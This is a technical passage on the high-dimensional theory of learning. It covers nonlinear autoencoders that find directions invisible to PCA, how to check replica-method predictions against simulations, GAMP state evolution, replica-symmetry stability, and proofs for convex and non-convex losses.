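If one removes both the noise and the skip connection, the network only has to reproduce its input. Cui and Zdeborová found that a tanh unit then learns essentially the first principal component, and that its error is never below that of PCA. So is there any benefit to non-linearity in such a network? *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* shows that there can be, using data with a direction that the covariance does not reveal. Each point is

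$$x=s\,u+W\,(t\,v+z),$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, $u$ and $v$ are random directions of length about one, and $s$ and $t$ are random numbers with mean zero, drawn afresh for each point. They depend on each other but are uncorrelated. The matrix $W$ shrinks the data along $v$ until their variance in that direction is exactly 1, the same as that of pure noise.

The paper presents this as a spiked model, meaning noise plus a few special directions. It is also a Gaussian mixture, because $x$ is Gaussian for any fixed $s$ and $t$. Each possible pair $(s,t)$ gives one cluster, and all clusters have the same covariance. A three-cluster version would center half the points at $-v$ and a quarter each at $v+au$ and $v-au$, before the shrinking. In the paper's main example, $s$ is a standard Gaussian and $t$ is $-\sqrt2$ when $|s|$ is below its median and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise, so there are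 infinitely many clusters.

The covariance of the data is $I+\mathbb E[s^2]\,uu^\top$. PCA and the equivalent linear autoencoder can therefore find $u$ but not $v$. A higher moment makes $v$ detectable. The correlation exponent $k^\star$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\mathbb E[s^kt]\neq0$, and equals 2 in the main example.

PCA begins to correlate with $u$ at

$$\alpha=\frac1{\mathbb E[s^2]^2},$$

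which is 1 in the main example. For any finite $k^\star\ge2$, approximate message passing recovers both $u$ and $v$ above this same threshold. One can see why no further data are needed. A rough estimate of $u$ gives a rough estimate of $s$ for every point. Averaging the points with weights $s^{k^\star}$ then leaves a component along $v$, since $\mathbb E[s^{k^\star}t]$ is not zero.

The autoencoder has one hidden unit and tied weights. Its loss, up to a constant, is $\frac12Q\,\sigma(h)^2-h\,\sigma(h)$, which is the denoising loss with $b=\Delta=0$. To see which activations can find $v$, the paper fixes the length of $w$ and expands the expected loss in the cosines $m_u$ and $m_v$ between $w$ and the two directions. The first term that can pull $w$ towards $v$ is proportional to

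$$\mathbb E[s^{k^\star}t]\;m_u^{k^\star}\,m_v,$$

multiplied by the Hermite coefficient of order $k^\star+1$ of the function $\sigma(z)^2-2z\sigma(z)$. If that coefficient vanishes, the pull disappears.

| Activation | Finds $v$ if $k^\star=2$ | Finds $v$ if $k^\star=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | No |
| $z^2$ | No | No |
| tanh | Not in general | Yes |
| ReLU | Yes | Not in general |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes |

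For tanh, the function is even, so its third coefficient is zero. For ReLU, the function is $-z^2$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, and its fourth coefficient is zero. Recovery fails only for some distributions of $s$ and $t$, since a higher moment can sometimes provide the missing pull. With the activation $z^2$, aligning with $u$ raises the loss, so gradient descent does not quickly find even the visible direction.

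The table describes gradient descent with unlimited data. For finite $\alpha$, the paper solves the replica equations and compares them with networks trained by Adam at $d=2000$. In the main example, ReLU and ELU units recover both directions at a finite $\alpha$, while linear units and a rescaled tanh recover only $u$. All the non-linear units studied need more data than PCA to recover $u$. The simulations agree with the theory apart from deviations below $\alpha\approx2$, which shrink as $d$ grows. For the ordinary tanh, however, the predicted loss at small $\alpha$ disagrees with simulations even at $d=6400$.

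### When a lower test loss means a worse representation

The linear autoencoder does not recover $v$ but has the lowest reconstruction error on both training and test data. With one hidden unit, the output lies on the line through $w$, and a linear unit of the right length returns the orthogonal projection of $x$, which is the closest point on that line to $x$. A non-linear unit with the same direction can only do worse. Turning $w$ from $u$ towards $v$ raises the error further, because the data vary less along $v$. In the denoising problem with two clusters, by contrast, aligning with $\mu$ was the only way to lower the error.

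The paper measures the quality of the representation with a second task, predicting the sign of $v^\top x$ from the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. Linear autoencoders perform at chance, while those with ReLU or ELU units do substantially better. The reported error rates come from averaging points with the same label within batches of 100, which is easier than classifying single points. Averaging does not help the linear autoencoder, though, because its weights contain no information about $v$.

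The reconstruction error can also rank two non-linear networks wrongly. A ReLU unit has a higher test loss than an ELU unit, yet it predicts the labels better once $\alpha$ is large enough. Adding a second hidden unit lowered the test loss for every activation tried, but slightly reduced the alignment with the hidden directions. Choosing the activation or the width by validation loss would therefore select the worse representation in these cases.

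## Comparing the predictions with simulation

When a simulation disagrees with the saddle-point equations, the problem may be in the equations, the code or the optimiser. A linear classifier with the square loss is a good first test because one can work out every predicted value by hand. For two clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ with $\|\mu\|=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the earlier calculation gave $m=0.369$, $q=0.247$, a test error of 0.229 and a training error of 0.057. A simulation with $d=1000$ and $n=2000$ should reproduce all four numbers.

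### Setting up the simulation

The most common mistake is to scale the loss and the ridge penalty differently in the code than in the theory. Each program in the table sets $\lambda=1$ but writes the risk differently. The second column gives the equivalent $\lambda$ in the theory's convention.

| How the code writes the risk | Effective $\lambda$ | $m$ | $q$ | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
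| As in the theory | 1 | 0.369 | 0.247 | 0.229 | 0.057 |
| Square loss without the factor 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.354 | 0.241 | 0.050 |
| Average of the losses instead of their sum | 2000 | 0.001 | 0.0000015 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Local field without $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.282 | 0.042 |
| Both of the last two changes | 2 | 0.305 | 0.154 | 0.219 | 0.068 |

Dropping the factor 1/2 changes the test error by only 1.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. But it raises $m$ by 13 per cent and $q$ by 43 per cent. This is why one should compare the summary statistics as well as the errors. (If the code omits $1/\sqrt d$, one has to multiply its weights by $\sqrt d$ before computing $m$ and $q$.)

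The measured $m_k$ and $q_k$ also make a large test set unnecessary, because the earlier formula, which is exact at every $d$, gives the test error from them. Estimating an error near 0.2 from 1000 test points would add sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With hidden units, one evaluates the formula by drawing $r$-dimensional local fields instead of $d$-dimensional inputs. A small test set is still useful because it can reveal a mistake in the formula.

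If the theory assumes $\|\mu\|=1$, the code should rescale $\mu$ to exactly that length. A vector with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$ has a squared length that varies by about 4.5 per cent at $d=1000$. For the rule that averages the labelled points, this variation alone changes the test error by about 0.7 percentage points from one draw to the next.

Training should use the full batch and run to convergence, since the equations describe the minimiser. Mini-batch descent with a constant step size keeps moving around the minimum, and stopping early acts as an additional penalty. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, the gradient shows how much is left to gain:

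$$\frac{\mathcal R(w)-\mathcal R(\hat w)}{d}\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal R(w)\|^2}{2\lambda d}.$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the bound weakens and training slows down. For the square loss at $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the curvature of the risk is about 4000 times larger in the steepest direction than in the flattest, so plain gradient descent needs many thousands of steps. With the square loss, one can instead solve the linear system directly. For other losses, a method that estimates the curvature, such as L-BFGS, usually converges much faster than gradient descent.

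### How the deviations shrink with dimension

Two kinds of deviation remain in a correct simulation. The error varies from one training set to another by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, and its average over training sets typically differs from the limit by order $1/d$. The averaging rule shows both exactly. With $\|\mu\|=1$ and identity covariance, its test error is $Q(t)$ with

$$t=\left[1+\frac{X}{(\sqrt n+g)^2}\right]^{-1/2},$$

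where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $X$ is an independent chi-squared variable with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. At $\alpha=2$ the limiting error is 0.207. The standard deviation between training sets is 0.8 percentage points at $d=100$, 0.25 at $d=1000$ and 0.08 at $d=10{,}000$. The average differs from the limit by only about $-0.01/d$, which no ordinary simulation would detect.

Other classifiers have larger average shifts. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* measured them for a linear classifier that learns from a teacher. At large enough $d$, the average test error was linear in $1/d$ and extrapolated to the theoretical value. The error was slightly lower in finite dimension than the theory predicts. The spread between training sets extrapolated to zero.

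The same procedure works for a mixture. One keeps $\alpha$ fixed, trains at several dimensions, such as 250, 500, 1000 and 2000, and plots the averages against $1/d$. Averaging over ten training sets reduces the random variation at each dimension by a factor of about three. Because a data set has $\alpha d^2$ entries, many small simulations give a more precise average than a few large ones for the same amount of computation. But they don't remove the shift of order $1/d$, so at least one large dimension is also needed.

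Simulations converge to the predictions most slowly near a phase transition, where small differences between training sets have large effects. An overlap that vanishes in the high-dimensional limit has a typical size of order $1/\sqrt d$ in a simulation, or about 0.03 at $d=1000$, and averaging its absolute value does not remove it. Below a threshold, simulations should therefore show an overlap that shrinks as $d$ grows, not one that is exactly zero.

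### What a mismatch suggests

If the gap between simulation and prediction does not shrink as $d$ grows, the most useful quantity to compare is the regularised risk per dimension, whose predicted minimum is the free energy $f$. The test error is less informative here, because a minimum with higher risk can have a lower test error.

| Observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ and $q$ match the prediction for another $\lambda$ | Scaling mistake | See whether the two values of $\lambda$ differ by 2, $\alpha$, $d$ or $n$ |
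| The risk is above $f$ and the gradient is not small | Unfinished training | Train longer or use a better optimiser |
| The gradient is small, but different starts reach clearly different risks | Local minima | Start from weights aligned with the means |
| The risk is below $f$ by more than the random variation | The solver returned the wrong branch | Start the solver from the measured $m$ and $q$ |
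| Many starts reach different weights with nearly the same risk, all above $f$ | Possibly broken replica symmetry | Test the stability of the replica-symmetric solution |

A risk below $f$ suggests an error in the prediction, because $f$ is supposed to be the minimum. If the solver finds no lower solution, the next thing to check is whether the equations contain a mistake. A risk above $f$ is harder to interpret, because training may be stuck or $f$ may be too low. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, for example, replica symmetry gives a ground-state energy of $-0.80$ per spin, below the correct value of $-0.76$. Before comparing the weights from different initializations, one has to sort the hidden units, as when comparing two runs of the solver.

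Starting the simulation from weights aligned with the means helps check whether a predicted minimum exists, but random starts are needed to see whether gradient descent reaches it in ordinary training.

### GAMP as a second check

Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) provides a check that does not rely on gradient descent. The algorithm runs on an actual data set, and the saddle-point equations describe its progress round by round. For each input coordinate $i$, it stores the $r$ weights $\hat w_i$ attached to that coordinate and an $r\times r$ matrix $A_i$, which measures how far they move under a small force. For the classifier, each round starts by computing three quantities for every training point:

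$$V_\nu=\frac1d\sum_i(x_i^\nu)^2A_i,\qquad \omega_\nu=\frac{\hat w^\top x^\nu}{\sqrt d}-V_\nu f_\nu^{\text{old}},\qquad f_\nu=V_\nu^{-1}\big(p_\nu-\omega_\nu\big).$$

Here $p_\nu$ is the proximal point of $\omega_\nu$, and $f_\nu^{\text{old}}$ is the force from the previous round. The algorithm then updates the weights of every coordinate:

$$H_i=-\frac1d\sum_\nu(x_i^\nu)^2\,\nabla_\omega f_\nu,\qquad A_i=(\lambda I+H_i)^{-1},\qquad \hat w_i\leftarrow A_i\Big(\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_\nu x_i^\nu f_\nu+H_i\hat w_i\Big).$$

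The term $-V_\nu f_\nu^{\text{old}}$ distinguishes this from a simpler iteration. It removes the effect that the point $x^\nu$ had on its own local field in the previous round, and so recovers the field $\omega$ from the earlier argument that left out one training point. The term $H_i\hat w_i$ similarly corrects for a weight's influence on itself.

Because of these corrections, the summary statistics follow closed equations. For points in cluster $k$, $\omega_\nu$ behaves like the field of a new point, so it is Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and covariance $q_k$, and $V_\nu$ is close to a fixed matrix $V_k$. The sum that updates $\hat w_i$ has many weakly dependent terms, so it is also Gaussian, with a mean set by the $\hat m_k$ and a covariance set by the $\hat q_k$. Each round therefore updates $m_k$, $q_k$ and $V_k$ through the saddle-point equations, and the resulting sequence is called state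 evolution. When the values stop changing, they solve the saddle-point equations.

Cui derives this result for the general template from belief propagation, an older algorithm that sends separate messages between every training point and every coordinate. With two hidden units, $n=2000$ and $d=1000$, the messages contain 72 million numbers. In the limit, GAMP gives the same result using a number of variables proportional to $d$. The derivation assumes the incoming messages are only weakly correlated.

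The worked example shows state evolution in numbers. Starting from $\hat w_i=0$ and $A_i=1$, the first few rounds give:

| Round | $m$ | $q$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.184 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Limit | 0.369 | 0.247 | 0.229 |

After one round, the weights are proportional to the average of the labelled points, so the test error equals the one found earlier for a very strong ridge penalty. Later rounds overshoot the limit by less and less. GAMP run on simulated data should reproduce every row up to finite-size fluctuations, so this comparison tests the equations at several values of $m$ and $q$, not only at the solution.

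When GAMP converges, the gradient of the risk at its weights is zero. The proof takes three steps. First, at a fixed point the old and new forces are equal, so the definition of $f_\nu$ gives

$$p_\nu=\omega_\nu+V_\nu f_\nu=\frac{\hat w^\top x^\nu}{\sqrt d}.$$

The proximal point is thus the network's actual local field on the training point. Second, $f_\nu=-\nabla\ell(y^\nu,p_\nu)$ for a differentiable loss, as in the saddle-point equations. Third, the term $H_i\hat w_i$ cancels from both sides of the weight update, which leaves

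$$\lambda\hat w_i+\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_\nu x_i^\nu\,\nabla\ell\Big(y^\nu,\frac{\hat w^\top x^\nu}{\sqrt d}\Big)=0 .$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of the risk with respect to $\hat w_i$. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, GAMP has therefore found the global minimum.

When the hidden layer is trained, a solution of the equations can describe a critical point other than the global minimiser, so agreement between GAMP and the equations does not show that GAMP has found the global minimiser. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) shows a related problem for learners that know the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights. In this setting, GAMP reaches the lowest possible error if state evolution converges to the solution that the exact formula selects, but has a higher error if state evolution converges to a different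 one. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) uses state evolution to prove the replica formula for a class of non-convex problems.

### A test with ten trained hidden units

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared the replica predictions with the results of two training methods for networks whose hidden layer is fully trained. The student has the same architecture and output weights as the teacher. The main simulations used $r=10$ and $d=500$, so they also tested whether the theory, which assumes a large $r$, works with ten units.

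The ratio $\tilde\alpha=n/(rd)$ is the number of training points per trained weight, so $\tilde\alpha=1$ means 5000 points here. The simulations used the square loss without label noise, and either ReLU or error-function (erf) activations.

One method was ordinary full-batch gradient descent. The other was Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\mathcal R(w)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta,$$

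where $\eta$ is the step size and $\zeta$ has standard Gaussian entries. With small steps and enough time, this process samples from the Gibbs measure at inverse temperature $\beta$. It can therefore test the replica formulas at finite temperature, before the limit $\beta\to\infty$. Some runs started from random weights. Others had a "planted" start, the teacher's weights plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.7.

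The equations have up to three types of solution. In the permutation-symmetric solution, every student unit is equally correlated with every teacher unit. In the specialised solution, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. In the memorisation solution, the student units differ from one another but do not align with particular teacher units, and the network generalises poorly. For the activation $h^2$ at $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, only the symmetric solution exists up to $\tilde\alpha\approx0.7$. Above that value, the specialised solution has the lowest free energy.

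In Langevin dynamics simulations at $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the measured test errors and teacher-student overlaps agreed closely with the theory for both ReLU and erf activations. As the sample grew, the network specialised gradually with ReLU units but abruptly with erf units, where the result also depended on the initialisation. Runs with a planted initialisation followed the specialised solution even at sample sizes where it was only metastable (locally stable but not the best). Randomly initialised runs stayed unspecialised at sample sizes somewhat beyond the predicted transition. At every sample size, runs from at least one of the two initialisations matched a locally stable solution of the equations.

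**Gradient descent.** To approximate the minimiser of the risk, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues ran Langevin dynamics at $\beta=10^4$ and gradient descent without noise, both with $\lambda=0.01$. From random starts, both methods followed the memorisation solution at small $\tilde\alpha$. With more data, gradient descent switched to an error close to that of the specialised solution, but only at $\tilde\alpha\approx2.3$ for ReLU (11,500 training points) and 2.5 for erf (12,500). The theory predicts that the minimiser switches at a smaller $\tilde\alpha$. Between the predicted transition and these values, the equations describe the trained network well only if one uses the metastable solution.

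The theory predicts the errors of the different solutions more reliably than it predicts which one gradient descent will find. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be attracted to unusual weight configurations that the calculation does not describe. They also think explaining why random Langevin runs get stuck may require replica symmetry breaking.

The design limits how precise the comparison can be. Each point comes from a single data set, and gradient descent ran from a single start. The error bars for Langevin dynamics show the variation between 500 weight configurations sampled during training, not the variation between data sets. The test errors come from 1000 new points. More runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since a single gradient descent run took up to 16 hours and a Langevin run up to 58.

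The study also illustrates the scaling problem, because its main text includes factors of 1/2 in the square loss and the ridge penalty, but its description of the numerical experiments omits them. This makes no difference for gradient descent, because doubling the whole risk leaves its minimiser unchanged. For Langevin dynamics, omitting the factors is equivalent to doubling $\beta$, so anyone repeating the experiment at $\beta=10$ has to check which convention the code uses.

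In classification experiments with the hinge loss, the accuracy also matched the specialised solution's prediction. All these runs used planted initialisation, so they confirm the prediction but do not show that training from random weights would reach that solution.

This study draws all its inputs from a single Gaussian with identity covariance, so it tests the replica method on a trained hidden layer but not on a mixture. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues expect their approach to extend to mixtures with general means and covariances but leave this for future work.

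*Attention Head Specialization* comes closer to testing both together, although its network is an attention layer. Each input consists of several vectors of Gaussian noise, and the network has to find the one that also contains a signal. In one version, the signal can be in any of ten vectors and part of it has a random sign, so the input is a mixture of 20 Gaussian clusters. The layer has two trained weight vectors, called heads, which act as the hidden units.

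The simulations used dimensions $d$ between 2000 and 6000 and trained the layer with full-batch L-BFGS until convergence. Each setting was repeated with ten seeds, and each seed changed both the data and the initial weights. The initial weights were random but exactly orthogonal to the signal directions, which removed the accidental alignment of order $1/\sqrt d$ that a fully random start would have. Where the equations had several solutions, the study used the one with the lowest regularised training loss as its prediction.

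The simulated errors and overlaps both matched this prediction. With little data, the two heads learned the same pattern, and above a threshold amount of data, each specialised in one of the two signs. With a weaker ridge penalty, the heads differed over an intermediate range only because they fitted noise, much as in the memorisation solution. The simulations, at $d=6000$, also reproduced this range. This agreement supports replica symmetry in a regime where, according to the study, the assumption needs particular scrutiny.

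## Judging whether replica symmetry holds and what has been proved

Replica symmetry is safe to assume for a convex loss with a ridge penalty, because the risk has a single minimum. With a trained hidden layer, the risk can have many minima, so one has to check the assumption at each solution.

### A test of local stability

The physicists Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless introduced the standard check in 1978, for a spin glass. The idea is to see whether a small difference between two replicas grows or dies out. Suppose one runs GAMP twice on the same data, from slightly different weights near the solution. For one hidden unit and clusters with the same covariance $\Delta I$, each round multiplies the mean squared difference between the two sets of local fields by

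$$\Lambda=\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\big(1-p_k'(\omega_k)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $p_k'$ is the derivative of the proximal point. Replica symmetry is locally stable if $\Lambda<1$. Physicists call this the replicon condition.

A convex loss with a ridge penalty always satisfies it. For a smooth loss,

$$1-p_k'=\frac{V\ell''}{1+V\ell''},$$

with $\ell''$ taken at the proximal point. If the loss is convex, this fraction lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the fraction itself. The saddle-point equations fix $\alpha$ times the average of the fraction at $V\hat V=1-\lambda V/\Delta$, where $\hat V$ is summed over clusters. Hence $\Lambda\le1-\lambda V/\Delta<1$.

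$\Lambda$ is only 0.17 in the earlier two-cluster example, which uses the square loss with $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=1$. Without a penalty, $\Lambda$ equals $\alpha$ when $\alpha<1$ and $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha>1$, so it reaches 1 exactly at the interpolation peak, $\alpha=1$.

When the loss curves downwards, $\ell''$ is negative and the fraction falls without bound as $V\ell''$ approaches $-1$. Below that value the inner minimisation is no longer convex and the proximal point can jump. A jump makes $\Lambda$ infinite because two local fields a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart lie on opposite sides of it with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their mean squared difference after one round is therefore of order $\varepsilon$, much larger than the original $\varepsilon^2$.

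This matters for narrow ReLU networks. For one ReLU unit with output weight 1, the square loss and a point with label 1, the proximal point jumps at $\omega=1-\sqrt{1+V}$. At $V=1$, where this threshold is $\omega=-0.41$, the proximal point jumps from $-0.41$ to $0.29$. The jump occurs for every positive $V$, so the replica-symmetric equations for such a network, including the four-unit XOR network, are only an approximation at zero temperature. The approximation should improve with more data, since the jump has size about $V$ when $V$ is small. A smooth activation with bounded curvature has no jump once $V$ is small enough.

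With several hidden units, the difference between the two runs is described by an $r\times r$ matrix $D$, and one round changes it to

$$D\;\to\;\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[J_kDJ_k^\top\big],\qquad J_k=\nabla_\omega p_k-I .$$

Replica symmetry is stable if this linear map has no eigenvalue of size 1 or more.

The condition also has a geometric meaning. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at the minimiser. For one unit and identity covariance, differentiating the equation for $V$ with respect to $\lambda$, while holding the distribution of $\ell''$ fixed, gives

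$$\frac1d\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H^{-2}=\frac{V^2}{1-\Lambda}.$$

As $\Lambda$ approaches 1, the lower edge of the spectrum of $H$ reaches zero, and the weights can move in many directions with almost no increase in the loss. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) derives the same link between the replicon condition and the edge of the spectrum. One remark in the paper omits the derivative of the proximal point, but the main formula includes it. The condition can therefore be checked in simulation by training the network, computing the smallest eigenvalues of $H$, and seeing whether they stay away from zero as $d$ grows.

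For the two-unit XOR network that was solved by hand,

$$\Lambda=\frac{\alpha V^2(1+V^2)}{(1-V^2)^2}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is 0.16 for the informative solution and exactly 1 for the uninformative one. The uninformative solution is a saddle point of the risk there, but $\Lambda$ does not show this because the direction towards $\mu_1$ contributes only one of the $d$ eigenvalues. Detecting it requires the earlier matrix $\mathcal K_1$. Both tests are local, so they cannot rule out a better solution some distance away, or a form of symmetry breaking in which distant minima dominate while the symmetric solution is still stable.

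### What broken symmetry says about the risk

Montanari and Zhou use the term replica symmetry breaking for a landscape with many well-separated near-optimal weights. The risks of these weights are roughly independent random values. Two networks drawn from the Gibbs measure at low temperature may then be in the same minimum or in different ones, so their overlap no longer has a single value.

The simplest description, one-step symmetry breaking, uses an overlap $q_1$ for networks in the same cluster of minima and a smaller overlap $q_0$ for networks in different clusters. A third parameter gives the probability that two sampled networks come from different clusters. In full replica symmetry breaking, clusters contain smaller clusters at every scale, and the overlap can take a continuous range of values.

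Montanari and Zhou give the corresponding formula for one hidden unit with weights of fixed length, Gaussian inputs and labels from a teacher. A non-decreasing function $\mu(t)\ge0$ describes the clustering, with $t$ running from the squared alignment with the teacher up to 1. One starts from minus the Moreau envelope of the loss at $t=1$ and solves

$$\partial_tf+\frac12\,\mu(t)\,(\partial_xf)^2+\frac12\,\partial_x^2f=0$$

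backwards in $t$. If $\mu=0$, this is the heat equation, and solving it averages the envelope over a Gaussian variable. That average is the energetic potential of the replica-symmetric calculation. Allowing a non-zero $\mu$ can only raise the predicted minimal risk, so the replica-symmetric value is either correct or too low. The full formula is still a conjecture.

Replica symmetry can hold for one task and fail for another on the same network. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, studied a one-hidden-layer network in which each hidden unit receives a separate block of inputs. The inputs come from a single standard Gaussian and the labels from a teacher with the same architecture. The activation is the error function, and the student minimises the square loss with a ridge penalty. The input dimension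 goes to infinity first, then the width. The jumps described above do not occur in this limit, because the inner minimisation is over the network's output and the square loss is convex in that output.

In regression, where the label is the teacher's real-valued output, the replica-symmetric solution described the network at every sample size and ridge strength examined. Results from gradient descent with 2000 inputs and 20 hidden units, averaged over 20 seeds, matched it closely. Annesi and colleagues stress that this was not guaranteed, since the loss is not convex in the weights and the student is not Bayes-optimal.

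In classification, where the label is only the sign of the teacher's output, they found three regimes at small $\lambda$:

- With few data points per weight, replica symmetry holds.
- In an intermediate window, the exact solution has full replica symmetry breaking.
- With more data, replica symmetry returns, the student aligns much better with the teacher, and the test error drops sharply.

At $\lambda=0.001$ the change from the second regime to the third is abrupt, and both solutions appear to coexist over some range of $\alpha$. At larger $\lambda$ the change is gradual, and with a strong enough penalty the window disappears. The tasks may behave differently because the student can reproduce a real-valued teacher exactly, but can match outputs of exactly $\pm1$ only by fitting peculiarities of the training sample.

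Inside the window, at five data points per weight and $\lambda=0.001$, one step of replica symmetry breaking substantially changed the predicted length of the weights at low temperature. Going from one step to twenty changed it only slightly and left the other order parameters practically the same. One step is therefore a good approximation here, and it requires only a few more unknowns than the replica-symmetric solution.

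The minima are marginal throughout the window, not only at its ends, meaning that the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum is at zero. The gradient descent simulations reproduced this. The simulated spectrum differed slightly in shape from the predicted one, probably because reaching equilibrium is extremely slow in such a landscape.

### Proofs for convex losses on mixtures

For two clusters, most of the early proofs use an inequality for Gaussian processes due to Yehoram Gordon. Take clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ and multiply every training point by its label, so that $y^\nu x^\nu=\mu+z^\nu$ with standard Gaussian noise $z^\nu$. One then treats the fields $h_\nu$ as free variables and enforces their definition with multipliers $u_\nu$:

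$$\min_{w,h}\max_u\;\sum_\nu\left[\ell(h_\nu)+u_\nu\Big(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt d}+\frac{w^\top z^\nu}{\sqrt d}-h_\nu\Big)\right]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

The noise enters only through $u^\top Zw$, where $Z$ is the $n\times d$ matrix with rows $z^\nu$. Gordon's inequality compares this problem with a simpler one, in which

$$u^\top Zw\quad\text{becomes}\quad\|w\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,\tilde g^\top w,$$

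with independent standard Gaussian vectors $g$ and $\tilde g$. The simpler problem contains $n+d$ random numbers instead of $nd$. It depends on $w$ only through its length and its projections on $\mu$ and $\tilde g$, so it reduces to an optimisation over a few scalars. The first term produces the Gaussian fields $\omega$, and the second leads to the quadratic cost in the Moreau envelope.

The inequality implies that, with high probability, the minimum of the original problem is not appreciably below that of the simpler one. If the problem is convex in $w$ and concave in $u$, exchanging the minimum and the maximum gives the opposite bound, so the two minima agree in the limit. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues used this argument to prove their two-cluster formulas for general convex losses.

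According to Loureiro and colleagues, two obstacles had stopped this method from covering $K$ clusters in general. First, a classifier with several outputs has a weight matrix instead of a vector. An earlier proof for the square loss got around this by using the geometry of least squares, but that approach does not work for the cross-entropy loss, which couples all the outputs in a single term. Second, clusters with different covariances correlate with the weights in different ways, so the single length $\|w\|$ can no longer describe the noise.

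Loureiro and colleagues built their proof on approximate message passing. They split the data matrix into one block per cluster and separated out the overlaps between the weights and the means. They then designed an iteration on matrices whose fixed point satisfies the same optimality condition as the minimiser of the risk. Existing theorems on message passing give the exact limiting distribution of the iterates after any fixed number of rounds, even when the blocks have different distributions. The remaining step, showing that the iteration converges, relies on convexity, because the proximal operator of a convex function never moves two points farther apart.

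Besides the conditions on the mixture and the unique solution of the saddle-point equations mentioned earlier, the theorem requires a convex loss and a convex penalty whose sum grows without bound as the weights grow. Either this sum must be strictly convex, or the loss must be strictly convex and the penalty must be the $\ell_1$ norm.

These conditions cover the hinge loss with a ridge penalty and the square loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty, but not the hinge loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty, since neither the loss nor the penalty is strictly convex. They also exclude the unpenalised logistic loss on separable data, because this loss has no minimiser there.

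Recent work has extended both tools. In *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications* (2024), Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues found a new pair of Gaussian processes that satisfy Gordon's conditions. Their theorem allows the rows of the data matrix to have different distributions, so unequal covariances are no longer an obstacle for binary classification. *A Convergence Analysis of Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions* (2024) studies convergence, with multi-class classification as an application.

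For a trained hidden layer, the obstacle to a proof is the non-linear activation, which makes the loss non-convex in the local fields, so the iteration need not converge. The number of units is not an obstacle, because the theorem of Loureiro and colleagues already allows several local fields per data point, one for each output.

### Proofs for non-convex losses on Gaussian inputs

*Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* combines the two methods to prove the replica-symmetric formula even when both the loss and the penalty are non-convex. The network has one unit, the inputs come from a single Gaussian with identity covariance, and the labels depend on one projection of the input.

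Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the minimal risk, since only the opposite bound needs convexity. To show that some weights attain this bound, the proof uses a message-passing algorithm initialized with a mixture of the teacher's weights and random noise, in the proportions given by the replica solution. The algorithm can't be run in practice because the teacher's weights are unknown, but the proof only requires that weights attaining the bound exist. If the stability condition holds, the iterates converge geometrically to weights whose risk equals the lower bound.

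In the notation of the saddle-point equations, the exact condition is

$$\alpha\;\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde w}{\partial\eta}\Big)^2\right]\,\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega}\Big)^2\right]<1 .$$

The first average measures how strongly a weight $\tilde w$ responds to a change in the noise $\eta$ acting on it. The second measures how strongly the force $f$ from a training point responds to a change in that point's local field. For a ridge penalty, the left-hand side is $\Lambda$. The condition must hold at a solution of the scalar optimisation that gives Gordon's bound, not just at any solution of the saddle-point equations.

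The theorem also requires proximal points without jumps, and either a penalty that grows at least quadratically or a bound on the length of the weights. The paper says the symmetric formula is known to be wrong when the stability condition fails. So for this class of problems, the physicists' local test is enough to prove a statement about the global minimum.

One application is regression with outliers. The Tukey loss levels off for large errors, so an outlier has little influence on the fit, but the loss is not convex. With the best settings for each loss, the Tukey loss had a lower predicted estimation error than the Huber loss, a standard convex choice, and simulations matched the prediction. The theorem requires a loss that keeps growing, so the paper adds a small cubic term to the Tukey loss at large errors.

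Montanari and Saeed prove a result about all the local minima instead of only the lowest. They too consider one unit, a single Gaussian and labels that depend on one projection. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where the gradient vanishes, to bound the expected number of local minima with given statistics, such as training loss and distance from the true weights. If the bound is exponentially small for every set of statistics except one, with high probability all local minima have the same training and test errors in the limit. They call this "rate trivialization".

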